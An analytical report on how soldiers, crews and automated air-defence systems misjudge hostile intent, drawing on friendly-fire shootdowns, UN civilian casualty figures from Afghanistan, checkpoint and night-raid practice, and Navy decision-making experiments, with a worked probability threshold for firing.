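Unofficial accounts suggest that a fighter pilot, rather than a missile battery, shot down the jets. People familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, and CENTCOM declined to comment. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report, also from unnamed sources, that a single pilot fired three missiles. An Iranian drone had recently got through Kuwait's defences and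 killed six US soldiers at a port, and one source said the Kuwaitis were already on edge when their radar showed jets flying toward them.

Iran offers another explanation. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports that three Iranian airmen told state television in June that their raid on a US Army camp in Kuwait, in two old F-5 fighters, caused the confusion. They have an obvious reason to claim credit, and they described a raid on the second day of the war, while the shootdown came on the morning of the third. However, CENTCOM's statement mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft, so a Kuwaiti pilot could reasonably have expected to encounter some.

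If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, its pilot was airborne in daylight and might have been able to fly closer and look at the jets, which Rogers could not do. However, missiles can hit from well beyond the distance at which a pilot can recognise an aircraft, and flying closer would have exposed him to attack if the jets had been Iranian. He apparently fired three times, which suggests that nothing he saw or heard after the first shot changed his mind. Gettysburg's crew likewise repeated their mistake within about a minute.

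The cause of a later loss is too uncertain to count it as a mistaken shootdown. An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot was rescued unhurt. Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports Iran's claim that another American F-16 had shot it down by mistake. The US military said it was investigating, and President Trump said the jet might have been hit or had a mechanical problem.

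### The cases compared

| Case | Error | Time available | What misled people | Who or what classified the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut, 1983 | Missed attack | Seconds after the truck broke through the wire | A truck in a car park looked ordinary | Human sentries |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Missed attack | Minutes | Iraqi jets had always left US ships alone | Human crew, with Phalanx on standby |
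| Tornado, 2003 | Wrongful shot | About a minute | Descent toward the battery, no IFF reply | Machine, accepted by the crew |
| F/A-18 near Karbala, 2003 | Wrongful shot | Probably less than a minute | A track that matched a ballistic missile | Machine, accepted by the crew |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrongful shot | Less than a minute | A false direction of approach, no answer from headquarters | Human operator, using a misaligned system |
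| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Wrongful shot and a near miss | Two launches about a minute apart | "Unknown" label, IFF failure, belief that all jets had landed | Human crew, using a faulty display |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Three wrongful shots | Not known | Reportedly, jets approaching soon after a deadly drone strike | Reportedly a human pilot |

Recent experience pushed people toward the error they made. Stark's crew had watched Iraqi jets pass harmlessly for months. The people who fired by mistake all had good reason to expect an attack, because a real one had come, or had seemed very likely, within the previous hours or days. That expectation probably helped them most of the time, but it also meant they needed very little further evidence to fire on an ambiguous track.

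Having a human in the chain did not prevent any of the wrongful shots. CNAS blames the Vincennes shootdown on overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it by combining the data for them. That is plausible, because the ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right and people reported it wrongly. The same explanation fits the Patriot cases poorly, because the computer mislabelled the aircraft and the crews had no good way to dispute the label.

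A human operator's veto adds safety only if he has information that the computer did not use, such as a flight plan or a call from another ship. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such information. Gettysburg's crew could have had it, since other people could see that the tracks were friendly, but it did not reach anyone who acted on it in time. These inquiries cannot separate misplaced trust in the machine from a simple lack of information, so experiments are needed to show how readily operators accept a machine's advice when they do have something to check it against.

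### The decisions that nobody investigates

Like the Vincennes inquiry, these investigations followed disasters, so the published record consists almost entirely of decisions that went wrong. This distorts how useful the indicators seem. In both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the aircraft that did not answer IFF was friendly. Houthi missiles and drones did not answer IFF challenges either, and when ships shot them down, the missing reply had correctly suggested a threat. A reader who knew only the first two cases might conclude that a missing reply is useless as evidence. Measuring its usefulness would require counting how many tracks that did not reply turned out to be hostile and how many friendly, including those at which nobody fired.

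The Defense Science Board came closest to doing this for Patriot, with its figures of 41,000 sorties and nine missiles. Those figures show how many chances for error there were, but not how often a battery briefly labelled a friendly jet as a missile and then corrected the label, or how often an operator stepped in. The 200 Houthi attempts are also a poor basis for calculating Gettysburg's error rate, because the aircraft at risk from its missiles were the friendly ones flying nearby, and nobody has published a count of those.

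Most near misses are also missing from the public record. The Navy's investigators described the missile that passed behind the second F/A-18, and the third jet that Gettysburg targeted, because they were already investigating the shootdown of the first. If both missiles had missed, the public might never have heard about the incident.

Missed attacks go unrecorded for a different reason. An attacker who loses his nerve, or whose missile fails to launch, causes no casualties, and the crew may never learn that they misjudged him. So the record includes the attack on USS Stark but not occasions, if there were any, when a captain let a real attacker come too close and escaped harm by luck.

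Learning from one disaster at a time also makes it easy to overcorrect. Stark's inquiry dealt with a captain who waited too long, and the new rules directed captains not to wait. Fogarty later investigated a captain who had fired too soon, and recommended keeping those rules unchanged. Neither investigator had to estimate how many airliners a more permissive rule would endanger for each warship it saved. An engineer who sets the firing threshold of an automatic system makes that trade-off even if nobody has estimated it, and the threshold applies to every track the system processes.

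## Casualty records and interviews from Afghanistan and Iraq

Those inquiries each covered one or a few engagements, mostly at sea or in the air. Soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq had to judge hostile intent far more often than any ship's captain, at checkpoints, on the road and inside people's homes. From 2008 the United Nations sorted civilian deaths in Afghanistan by type of operation, which comes closer to a count than anything in the naval record.

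The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic combined these figures with NATO and US military documents and about 50 interviews for its 2016 study. The clinic interviewed serving soldiers, veterans who had deployed between 2001 and 2011, military lawyers, journalists who had travelled with the troops, and other experts. The study lists no Afghan or Iraqi civilians among the interviewees, so its account of why civilians behaved as they did is mostly second-hand.

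### What the UN counted

The UN mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians whom "pro-government forces" killed. The term covers American, other foreign and Afghan troops.

| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Total | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of force | 41 | 36 | 45 | 38 | 14 | 31 | 205 | 7% |
| Searches and night raids | No figure | 98 | 80 | 63 | 54 | 37 | 332 | 11.3% |
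| Air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 | 187 | 126 | 118 | 1,513 | 51.6% |
| All deaths from pro-government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 | 410 | 316 | 341 | 2,931 | 100% |

The Taliban and other insurgents caused more civilian casualties than these forces did. The clinic singled out the three kinds of operation in the table because troops carrying them out often have to judge hostile intent. Together, these operations account for 2,050 deaths, about 70 per cent of the total.

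The UN did not record whether troops had claimed hostile intent, so that figure does not show how many people died because a soldier misjudged them. A family killed by a bomb aimed at a Taliban commander next door would be counted under air strikes, even though nobody had mistaken them for attackers. Conversely, some of the 881 deaths outside the three categories may have occurred because a soldier mistook a civilian for a gunman.

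The figures for raids are probably too low. The UN had no figures for 2008, and it warned that military secrecy made later figures hard to collect. The 11.3 per cent in the table is five years of raid deaths divided by six years of total deaths. Leaving 2008 out of the total raises the share to about 16 per cent.

Combining the deaths caused by Afghan and foreign forces is most misleading for 2013, when deaths from escalation of force more than doubled. Afghan forces, which did not operate under the American rules, caused most of that year's deaths from escalation of force.

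As in the naval cases, nobody counted the encounters that ended without a shot, so the table cannot give an error rate. There is no public figure for how many cars soldiers stopped in a year, how many drivers ignored a first warning, or how many bombers got through.

### At the checkpoint

Escalation of force accounts for the fewest deaths in the table, but it shows most clearly how soldiers judged intent, because in most cases nobody had attacked them yet. The US Department of Defense study *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) criticises the term for covering two different tasks. One is responding to an existing threat, such as a riot. The other is finding out whether there is a threat, by giving people an instruction and seeing whether they obey.

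The Army taught both tasks as "the 5 Ss", in versions that differ in an important way. In the older version, a soldier who had already decided that somebody was a threat would shout, show a weapon, shove, fire a warning shot and then shoot to kill. The later version was for a soldier who was still deciding:

1. Shout, or use hand signals or an air horn, to get the person's attention.
2. Shock the person with something non-lethal, such as a dazzling laser or a spotlight.
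3. Show the weapon and the intention to use it.
4. Take a split second to look again and reassess the threat.
5. Shoot to disable or eliminate it.

The later version has no warning shot and tells the soldier to look again before firing. Practice varied. Sergeant Graham Phillips, who served in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, told the clinic that his unit first pointed their rifle lasers at the ground in front of a car, which usually stopped it. If the driver kept coming, they pointed the lasers at the windscreen, which usually worked too. If neither worked, they fired a warning shot to one side, then shot at the engine block, and finally at the windscreen. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in about seven seconds, so the soldiers had little time for each step.

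The procedure treats a driver's failure to respond as evidence. An Army lawyer explained the reasoning: if a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers assume that the driver saw the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. That inference is only as good as its first step. Soldiers and officials described drivers who:

- had never met a checkpoint before and did not know what to do;
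- had faulty brakes;
- could not hear warning shots over the radio or the wind from an open window;
- were talking on a mobile phone;
- were driving without their glasses and could not read the signs;
- were disabled or drunk.

One officer said that nine times out of ten, when somebody came close enough for his unit to start the procedure, the person wasn't paying attention. That figure was a rough impression, and it includes the many times the driver then stopped. Still, several other veterans said that most such approaches turned out to be harmless.

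These explanations suggest a weakness in graduated warnings. A driver without his glasses may miss the sign, the hand signal and the raised rifle, all for the same reason. The soldier sees three separate refusals, but the second and third add little evidence of hostile intent. Soldiers can learn more from warnings of different kinds, such as a light and a horn, because a driver who misses one may notice the other.

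*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper by Larry Lewis for the US Joint Staff, reports more than 500 civilian casualties from escalation of force in Iraq in the first half of 2005. That was eight times the highest Afghan figure for a similar period, though Lewis warns that roads and traffic differed between the two countries. The problem drew wide attention after American soldiers shot at a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and her rescuers.

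Lewis writes that US forces changed their methods in mid-2005 and that people widely regarded the effort as successful. Figures that the clinic cites suggest that the improvement came later. They show 480 deaths and injuries in the second half of 2005 and 200 in the first half of 2006, though the two sets may not count the same things. In 2006 a new commander, General Peter Chiarelli, standardised the procedures and told troops to use warning shots only as a last resort and to consider how many people were in a car, because suicide bombers usually drove alone. Unlike speed, the number of occupants could help troops tell a bomber from a family in a hurry, but it would become less useful if bombers began to carry passengers.

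### Night raids

Unlike at a checkpoint, where civilians approach the soldiers, soldiers on a night raid break into civilians' homes and then judge how they react. At the peak, US forces carried out as many as 40 raids a night across Afghanistan. Each raid began as an offensive operation, often to capture or kill a particular suspect, but the soldiers also met the suspect's relatives, guests and neighbours, and could shoot them only if they seemed to be a threat.

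The way a raid starts makes that judgement harder. Soldiers kick in a door without warning and wake somebody who may not know who they are. He may shout at them, run away or confront them, and in Afghanistan he may own a gun to protect his family or animals. Any of these reactions can look like the start of an attack. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), wrote in a March 2010 order that an Afghan man has learned to respond aggressively in defence of his home and guests, especially when women are present, and that troops sometimes mistook this for an insurgent attack. He added that most people would respond the same way.

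A former platoon leader in Iraq told the clinic that hostile intent was "much harder" to judge in a night raid than at a checkpoint. He described breaking in on good intelligence about a terrorist and seeing someone jump up because the soldiers had woken and frightened him. He said his unit had made no such mistake, "but we sure could have".

In March 2010, troops searching for a Taliban commander in Wardak province called in three languages for everyone to come out. They found a man still inside a building and shot him dead. Officials said the troops had responded to what they "thought was hostile intent". The man turned out to be elderly. The official account does not give the time of day, but troops can make the same mistake during a daylight search. On 1 December 2010, a joint operation killed 15 people, and ISAF's investigators found that seven were civilians "killed due to 'hostile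 intent'".

The published statements on these cases omit what the victims did. The old man may have reached for something, refused to move or been slow to stand up. The military may have recorded this in its classified files. Outsiders know only that a soldier perceived hostile intent and was wrong, which does little to show which behaviour soldiers misread most often.

### What the military found in its own files

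The 2010 study was based on much better access than the clinic had. Generals Petraeus and McChrystal supported the work, and a core team of four, led from Harvard University, collected military data and interviewed troops on two visits to Afghanistan. The team found that soldiers sometimes saw hostile intent in civilians who were merely acting unexpectedly, and that some of the resulting deaths happened because troops did not wait when they could have. It also reviewed legal investigations in which US forces had justified shootings as self-defence but the need for force was disputed.

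Those soldiers could still have met the SROE's undemanding test of necessity. The investigators may have been asking the more ordinary question of whether the soldiers could have done something else.

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis distinguishes between civilians hit by the blast when troops attack a real enemy nearby and civilians whom troops mistake for the enemy. The US military had worked hard on the first problem with precision weapons and better planning, but a precise weapon does not help if the crew has chosen the wrong person. Lewis found that such misidentification was the main reason troops killed civilians in Afghanistan and had received less attention.

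CNA (2018), a research organisation with close ties to the US Navy, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Misidentification reportedly often resulted from self-defence engagements based on perceived hostile intent. In an area of daily attacks, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant and shot at him. A helicopter crew fired on a convoy of women and children because they thought it was about to attack.

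These three sources agree partly because they share evidence. The lead analyst of the 2010 study came from CNA. Lewis, who also worked for CNA, helped write that study and cites it for his 2013 finding. The clinic relies on both works. Outsiders cannot check the calculation because the Pentagon withheld parts of the 2010 study.

Even if the figure of one half is right, hostile intent accounts for only some of those cases. According to an Army handbook, the vast majority of civilian casualties happened in self-defence engagements, but self-defence also includes responding to an attack that has already begun. Gaston notes that most foreign soldiers who fired in Afghanistan did so after an ambush or a bomb, or at a car speeding toward a checkpoint. In July 2002 an American gunship killed people at a wedding party in Deh Rawud after aircrews had seen fire from the ground. If the gunship's crew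 thought they were under attack, they mistook that fire for a hostile act rather than predicting one.

Air strikes killed more people than the other two categories combined, and distance explains part of the danger. A soldier on the ground may be able to see that a man digging at night is working on an irrigation ditch, but an Army lawyer told the clinic that somebody in a helicopter might immediately assume he was burying a bomb. When ground troops under fire call for a strike, the pilot also relies on them to know who is in the target building, which they may be unable to see from where they are pinned down.

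### The commanders' directives

Between 2008 and 2012, successive ISAF commanders tried to reduce these deaths with tactical directives, which set out how troops in one theatre should use the force that the rules allow. Unlike ROE, a directive is not legally binding, but it can cover what troops should do as well as what they may do. The table lists the main directives and a new procedure from 2012, with the UN's figures for deaths before and after.

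| Guidance | What it asked for | Deaths in the relevant category |
|---|---|---|
| McKiernan, December 2008 | Better technique and training in escalation of force | 41 in 2008, 36 in 2009, 45 in 2010 |
| McChrystal, July 2009 | Limits on air strikes against residential areas | 552 in 2008, 359 in 2009, 171 in 2010 |
| McChrystal, March 2010 | Night raids with Afghan partners, in coordination with local elders | 98 in 2009, 80 in 2010 |
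| Allen, December 2011 | Further requirements for night raids | 63 in 2011, 54 in 2012 |
| Allen, after a strike in June 2012 killed 18 civilians | Strikes on homes only in self-defence, with no other option left | 187 in 2011, 126 in 2012 |
| Standard Operating Procedure 373, 2012 | Clearer definitions for escalation of force, including hostile intent | 38 in 2011, 14 in 2012, 31 in 2013 |

The first row is weak evidence that directives worked. The UN credited General McKiernan's guidance with reducing deaths from escalation of force during 2008, but the public version is dated 30 December 2008, too late to explain the reduction. Earlier guidance may have caused it, but deaths two years later were slightly higher than in 2008.

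None of the public versions of the directives mentions hostile intent. Generals McChrystal and Petraeus both wrote that their directives did not stop commanders from protecting their troops in self-defence when they had no other option. This was reasonable, but it left unchanged the permission most open to interpretation. Colonel Klein used that permission at Kunduz two months after McChrystal's directive on air strikes. According to the UN, Procedure 373 defined hostile intent more clearly, but the definition is classified, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 2005 text.

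Troops also misunderstood what the directives required. The US Department of Defense's 2010 study found that soldiers thought McChrystal's directive contained restrictions that it did not, and that mid-level commanders sometimes issued "clarifying" guidance that troops took to be stricter. Petraeus forbade subordinates to tighten his own directive without his approval. Lewis adds that some guidance unintentionally removed non-lethal options, leaving soldiers with fewer ways to test a threat before shooting.

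### Did the remedies work?

ISAF reported that civilian casualties caused by international forces fell by 83 per cent between 2008 and 2014, and credited its efforts to protect civilians. The UN recorded a 59 per cent fall in deaths, from 828 in 2008 to 341 in 2013. The two figures are hard to compare because ISAF counted injuries as well as deaths and left out casualties caused by Afghan forces.

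ISAF claimed that civilian casualties from air strikes fell by 97 per cent between 2008 and 2013, while the UN's count of deaths fell by 79 per cent. The UN also counted strikes by Afghan forces, but they had little air power at the time, so this explains only a small part of the gap. The two organisations probably disagreed about who had died in many strikes, or whether the dead were civilians. ISAF's 2008 baseline is also doubtful because, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, reliable military figures for Afghanistan begin only in 2009.

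A bigger problem is that international forces began to leave and carried out fewer operations, so they would have killed fewer civilians even if they had been no more careful. The UN gave the drop in operations as one reason for the fall in deaths from air strikes, along with the directives and a decrease in attacks that required air support. When casualties from night raids fell by a third in 2012, the UN could not tell whether troops had changed their methods or raided fewer homes.

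The best test is the period from 2009 to mid-2010, when the number of troops and the pace of operations were rising. The 2010 team found that total casualties stayed roughly constant, so they fell relative to troop numbers and the level of fighting. Casualties from air strikes fell outright in the year after McChrystal restricted such strikes. This is good evidence that his directive helped, though other changes in training and command attention came at about the same time.

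However, casualties from escalation of force and from direct fire by ground troops rose over the same period. By the first half of 2010, escalation of force was the largest single cause of the casualties that ISAF inflicted. In the UN table, air strikes killed almost four times as many people as escalation of force did in 2010, but the military also counted the wounded and left out casualties caused by Afghan forces. The rise could mean that troops with less access to air strikes relied more on their rifles, or just that there were more soldiers on the roads.

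One American counterterrorism force provides better evidence, because the team could calculate how many civilian casualties the force caused per operation. Special operations forces had caused about half of all US-inflicted civilian casualties between 2007 and mid-2009. This force changed how it selected and approached targets, and significantly reduced civilian harm without becoming less effective. Fewer raids cannot explain a lower casualty rate per raid, though easier targets could.

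The 2012 procedure for escalation of force may have worked too. Deaths dropped from 38 to 14 that year. They rose to 31 in 2013, but Afghan forces caused most of those, so international troops caused at most 15. The improvement among international troops therefore probably lasted, although they were running fewer checkpoints and convoys by then.

### The soldiers' objection

Many soldiers believed that commanders were putting troops at greater risk to protect Afghan civilians. A firefight at Ganjgal on 8 September 2009 became an example of this. The troops there did not get air support, and thought it had been denied because of McChrystal's new directive. Investigators later attributed the lack of support to a breakdown in communications at the unit's higher headquarters. The directive expressly allowed force in circumstances like theirs.

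Lewis, of Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, writes that the available data suggested efforts to protect civilians had "no apparent cost" to the mission and did not increase friendly casualties. The finding warrants some caution because his paper does not set out the calculation and his office had spent four years recommending such measures.

Restraint may even have made troops safer on average. *Recounting the Dead* links civilian casualties caused by ISAF to more insurgent attacks over the following six weeks. It also cites survey research which found that Afghans withdrew support from ISAF when it harmed civilians, but did not turn against the Taliban in the same way when it did. If these effects are real, shooting a harmless driver increases the risk to other soldiers.

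The soldier at the checkpoint takes the immediate risk, while others get most of the benefit. The Army's own handbook encouraged leaders to reward soldiers who put themselves at greater risk to avoid harming civilians, which implies that some soldiers would have to take that risk. A UN official recalled a company commander who told his troops not to use escalation of force procedures at all, because he would rather risk a bomb than hit innocent people. Other commanders would have thought that irresponsible. The average for the whole force does not settle what each commander owed his own troops, and no public data compare how many soldiers died because they hesitated with how many civilians lived as a result.

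An unmanned system at the same checkpoint could wait longer before firing because it would have no life to lose. That would answer part of the objection, as long as no soldiers or civilians were standing behind the system.

### Training or rewritten rules

The clinic wanted the Pentagon to rewrite the definition of hostile intent and improve training. Two decades earlier, Martins had argued that training mattered more. He criticised what he called the "legislative" model, in which authorities write rules of engagement like statutes, lawyers interpret them, and soldiers face punishment for breaking them. This model depends on a frightened soldier being able to recall a text and apply it to a new situation in seconds.

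His alternative, the "training" model, had four parts. Soldiers would learn a short set of permanent rules called RAMP: return fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and protect with deadly force only human life and designated property. They would rehearse these rules in scenarios ranging from peacekeeping to war. Commanders would adjust the rules through a standard set of alert conditions and add any special rules for an operation in a fixed format. RAMP still allows a soldier to fire first on signs of hostile intent, but the soldier would have practised recognising those signs before meeting them at a checkpoint.

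Much of what soldiers told the clinic supports his diagnosis. Phillips remembered a classroom session on hostile intent before his tour, but "nothing very specific" about indicators. Major Matthew Mason, whose Special Forces tours ran from 2003 to 2010, could not think of any training on hostile intent apart from battle drills. Lewis describes the same weakness across the force before 2009, when preparation for avoiding civilian casualties often meant a briefing from a lawyer. This met the legal requirement but left some troops feeling unprepared. Later courses added practice in escalation of force and vignettes from real incidents.

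Training can also teach the wrong lesson. At an Army centre in Germany, Phillips learned to spot bombs by looking for strange objects beside the road. The roads there were so clean that any box had to be the fake bomb. Iraq's roads were full of rubbish, and on one patrol he watched a child carry a box of it into the middle of the road, just as the exercise had taught him a bomber would. Specialist Jacob Sells said that in his training anyone with a gun was usually hostile, which was not true in Iraq. If Martins is right that soldiers under stress fall back on what they have rehearsed, unrealistic rehearsal could be worse than none. A threat-recognition system trained on data from the German exercise would raise the same false alarms.

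Experience in the field sometimes corrected such mistakes. Sergeant Devon McGinnis recalled that in Iraq in 2005, carrying a mobile phone could be reason enough for someone to be shot, because insurgents used phones to direct attacks and set off bombs. An investigation found that this was killing civilians, and the finding helped change the practice. On another deployment, a ten-year-old boy pointed a loaded rifle at a squad leader, who pushed the barrel aside even though most definitions of hostile intent would have allowed firing.

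Experience could also make soldiers quicker to fire. Captain Bob Hodges, an Army lawyer, said that troops who come under fire every day find more kinds of behaviour suspicious. In Sadr City, a district of Baghdad, American soldiers had been used to seeing local men patrol with guns. After an uprising there in March 2008, the soldiers needed much less evidence to infer hostile intent.

Working with local forces also gave foreign troops some of the knowledge they lacked. The 2010 team found lower rates of civilian casualties when foreign troops operated alongside Afghan units, who could read local behaviour and speak to people. Commanders may have chosen easier operations for these partnerships, which could help explain the lower rates. Afghan soldiers also had problems with fire discipline, and their later record at checkpoints suggests that they needed practice in the procedure as well as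 knowledge of the culture.

Training improved at the same time as the directives, and the United States never tried changing the definition alone, so none of this shows that training works better than a tighter definition. Martins's case is strongest in explaining why new wording would probably achieve little if soldiers first heard it in a lecture.

Forces also had difficulty retaining lessons. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, lessons about checkpoints in Iraq apparently did not reach troops in Afghanistan, and Afghan lessons about air strikes did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011. Lewis also cites a US Navy ship that fired on a small boat in the Persian Gulf as a sign that the problem extended beyond land wars.

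On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Kabul, an American drone killed ten civilians. The military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and had not seen the children outside the frame of the drone's video. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that assessments in Afghanistan had documented both kinds of error a decade earlier. RAND recommends copying the Air Force's approach to accidents, in which investigators do not seek to punish anyone and crews preparing for missions get the findings at once. The clinic had asked for something similar, with a database that would record mistakes about hostile intent separately from other causes.

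By 2024 US policy had moved some way in that direction. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) describes four tasks: understanding the civilian environment, mitigating harm, assessing it and responding to it. It argues that this learning, "if implemented", would help US forces adapt faster than their opponents in a major war. Defense Secretary Hegseth's March 2026 remarks about rules of engagement do not show whether the Pentagon still investigates and records civilian casualties as that policy required.

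## Experiments and calculations on judging hostile intent

Unlike the casualty records, laboratory experiments can give an error rate, because researchers count every decision, including decisions to hold fire. Simple arithmetic also shows which of the figures missing from those records matter most.

### A threshold for firing

Suppose the captain of the destroyer in the earlier example could put a number on the chance that the speedboat is attacking. Call that number *p*. Call the loss from a wrongful shot *W* and the loss from a missed attack *M*, on the same scale. Firing costs *W* if the boat is harmless, so the expected loss from firing is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Holding fire costs *M* if the boat is attacking, so the expected loss from holding fire is *p* × *M*. Firing is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

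*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The probability of attack at which a captain should fire depends only on the ratio between the two losses. A captain who considers them equal should fire when an attack is more likely than not, while one who considers a missed attack 19 times worse should fire at anything above 5 per cent. These two captains could agree on the probability that the speedboat is attacking and still give opposite orders. For a captain who counted only lives, and compared the 37 sailors who died aboard USS Stark with the 290 people who died aboard Flight 655, the threshold would be about 89 per cent.

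The SROE do not give such a number or a way to weigh the two losses, though the commander's obligation to defend the unit raises *M*. *W* depends on what the target is, if it is harmless. It is close to zero for a stray drone and enormous for an airliner, and the captain may not know which is on the screen.

The formula assumes that the shot will stop a real attacker, which the sentries in Beirut could not have counted on. If a shot would kill a harmless driver but stop only half of real attackers, the threshold rises from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that the captain gains nothing by waiting, which is often untrue.

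### What an indicator is worth

The captain still has to estimate *p*. In this invented example, an indicator appears in 90 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of harmless craft. Few real indicators are likely to be this good. The table applies it to 100,000 craft in quiet waters, where 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and in dangerous waters, where 1 in 50 is.

| | 1 in 1,000 hostile | 1 in 50 hostile |
|---|---|---|
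| All craft | 100 attackers, 99,900 harmless | 2,000 attackers, 98,000 harmless |
| Craft showing one indicator | 90 attackers, 4,995 harmless | 1,800 attackers, 4,900 harmless |
| Chance that such a craft is attacking | About 2% | About 27% |
| Craft showing two independent indicators | 81 attackers, about 250 harmless | 1,620 attackers, 245 harmless |
| Chance that such a craft is attacking | About 25% | About 87% |

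When the indicator appears, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18 in both places. The results differ because attackers are so rare in quiet waters that even the small percentage of harmless craft that show the indicator far outnumbers them.

In quiet waters, a captain with a 5 per cent threshold would hold fire on one indicator and shoot on two. Applied to all 100,000 craft, that policy would stop 81 attackers, miss 19 and destroy about 250 harmless craft. It makes sense if a missed attack is 19 times worse than a wrongful shot, but the families of the people in the harmless craft might dispute that ratio.

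A crew's expectations affect the result as much as the evidence does. Suppose a vague warning leads the crew of a ship in quiet waters to act as though 1 craft in 50 were hostile. After two indicators they will be 87 per cent sure of an attack when they should be 25 per cent sure. Stark's crew may have made the opposite mistake after months of harmless Iraqi flights.

The figures for two indicators hold only if the indicators are independent, meaning that a harmless craft that shows one is no more likely than other harmless craft to show the other. If both come from a single report, the second adds nothing, and the chance of an attack stays at 2 or 27 per cent. If that report is mistaken, neither indicator is evidence of an attack. Aboard Vincennes, one stray signal led to a spoken warning and then a label on a shared screen, and these could easily have seemed like separate confirmations.

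Two indicators together are also much weaker evidence when their innocent causes partly overlap, as when a driver without his glasses misses both a sign and a hand signal. If half of the harmless craft that show the first indicator also show the second, seeing both in dangerous waters raises the chance of an attack to only 40 per cent, instead of 87.

The absence of an indicator is also evidence. If a craft in dangerous waters shows one indicator but clearly lacks the other, the chance of an attack falls from 27 per cent to about 4 per cent. A crew that lists only the suspicious signs will still put the chance at 27 per cent. Captain Rogers's 16 reasons for firing did not include the airliner's civil transponder code, because nobody had told him that it was the only code the aircraft was sending.

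On the same numbers, escalation of force can be worthwhile even for a captain who greatly fears a missed attack, provided the warning separates attackers from harmless craft. A craft in dangerous waters that has shown one indicator has a 27 per cent chance of being an attacker, so the formula favours firing for a captain with a 5 per cent threshold. If a flare would make nine in ten harmless craft turn away but no attackers, the captain could fire the flare and shoot only at craft that keep coming, about 79 per cent of which would be attackers. This policy is better than firing immediately unless the delay lets more than about 13 per cent of attackers get through.

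### Testing experienced crews

The US Navy responded to the Stark and Vincennes disasters with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers studied officers who had to defend a ship near a coast, where warships, airliners and possible attackers share a small area.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why an aircraft's intent is hard to judge. Officers would use about twelve variables to judge its identity and intent if they had all the data, and two or three of these are rarely enough. Officers generally did not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat, and were more suspicious of one below 10,000. Many aircraft fly between those heights, as Flight 655 did in its last minutes. Speed is just as ambiguous, because a low-flying aircraft that slows down may be getting better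 targeting information, or its pilot may have some ordinary reason.

The programme's baseline tests put experienced officers through simulated missions with their usual equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the officers' mistakes. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or a closing one as moving away. They attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some formed an early view of a threat and kept it throughout the scenario, regardless of new information.

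These results make the false reports aboard Vincennes easier to explain. Scenario fulfillment may still be the cause, but the researchers attributed the same confusion of climb and descent in a simulator to the limits of short-term memory. Mixed-up track numbers were also common enough to make Dotterway's explanation more plausible, though neither finding proves what happened that day.

The researchers then built a display to reduce these errors, while deliberately leaving the decisions to the officers. It plotted each aircraft's past altitude and distance, so that officers did not have to remember them, and put an arrow beside the altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with any assumptions behind it.

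Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team worked through two scenarios with it and two without it, in varied order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many aircraft, little time and much ambiguity. With the display, teams spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, spotted more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive action against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant.

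However, eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own design. They could not tell which parts of the display had helped. The increase in defensive actions against real threats also reflects only missed attacks, not harmless aircraft mistaken for threats. A crew can miss fewer attacks by treating more aircraft as threats, so judging the result would also require the number of harmless aircraft that the same teams challenged or engaged.

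### The cues officers use

A follow-up programme looked more closely at how officers rate an aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarised the results in 2002. The participants were US Navy personnel with, on average, three and a half years of air defence experience aboard Aegis ships. They drew on 18 cues in all, but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. Six cues mattered most, in this order:

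1. where the aircraft came from;
2. its IFF reply;
3. intelligence reports;
4. its altitude;
5. how close it was to an air corridor;
6. its radar emissions.

The order of the cues helps explain why Flight 655 was at risk of being judged hostile from the start. An airliner leaving an Iranian airfield used by fighters would look suspicious on the most important cue, and a mistaken IFF reply would make it look suspicious on the second. The officer would consider its altitude and the air corridor later, after forming a view of what the aircraft was.

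The officers began with an idea of the aircraft's type, such as an airliner or a military jet, and compared the cues with what they expected of that type, rather than weighing all the evidence before deciding. When a cue did not fit, they kept the original idea, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they offered an explanation for the conflict. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched to a different type because of conflicting data.

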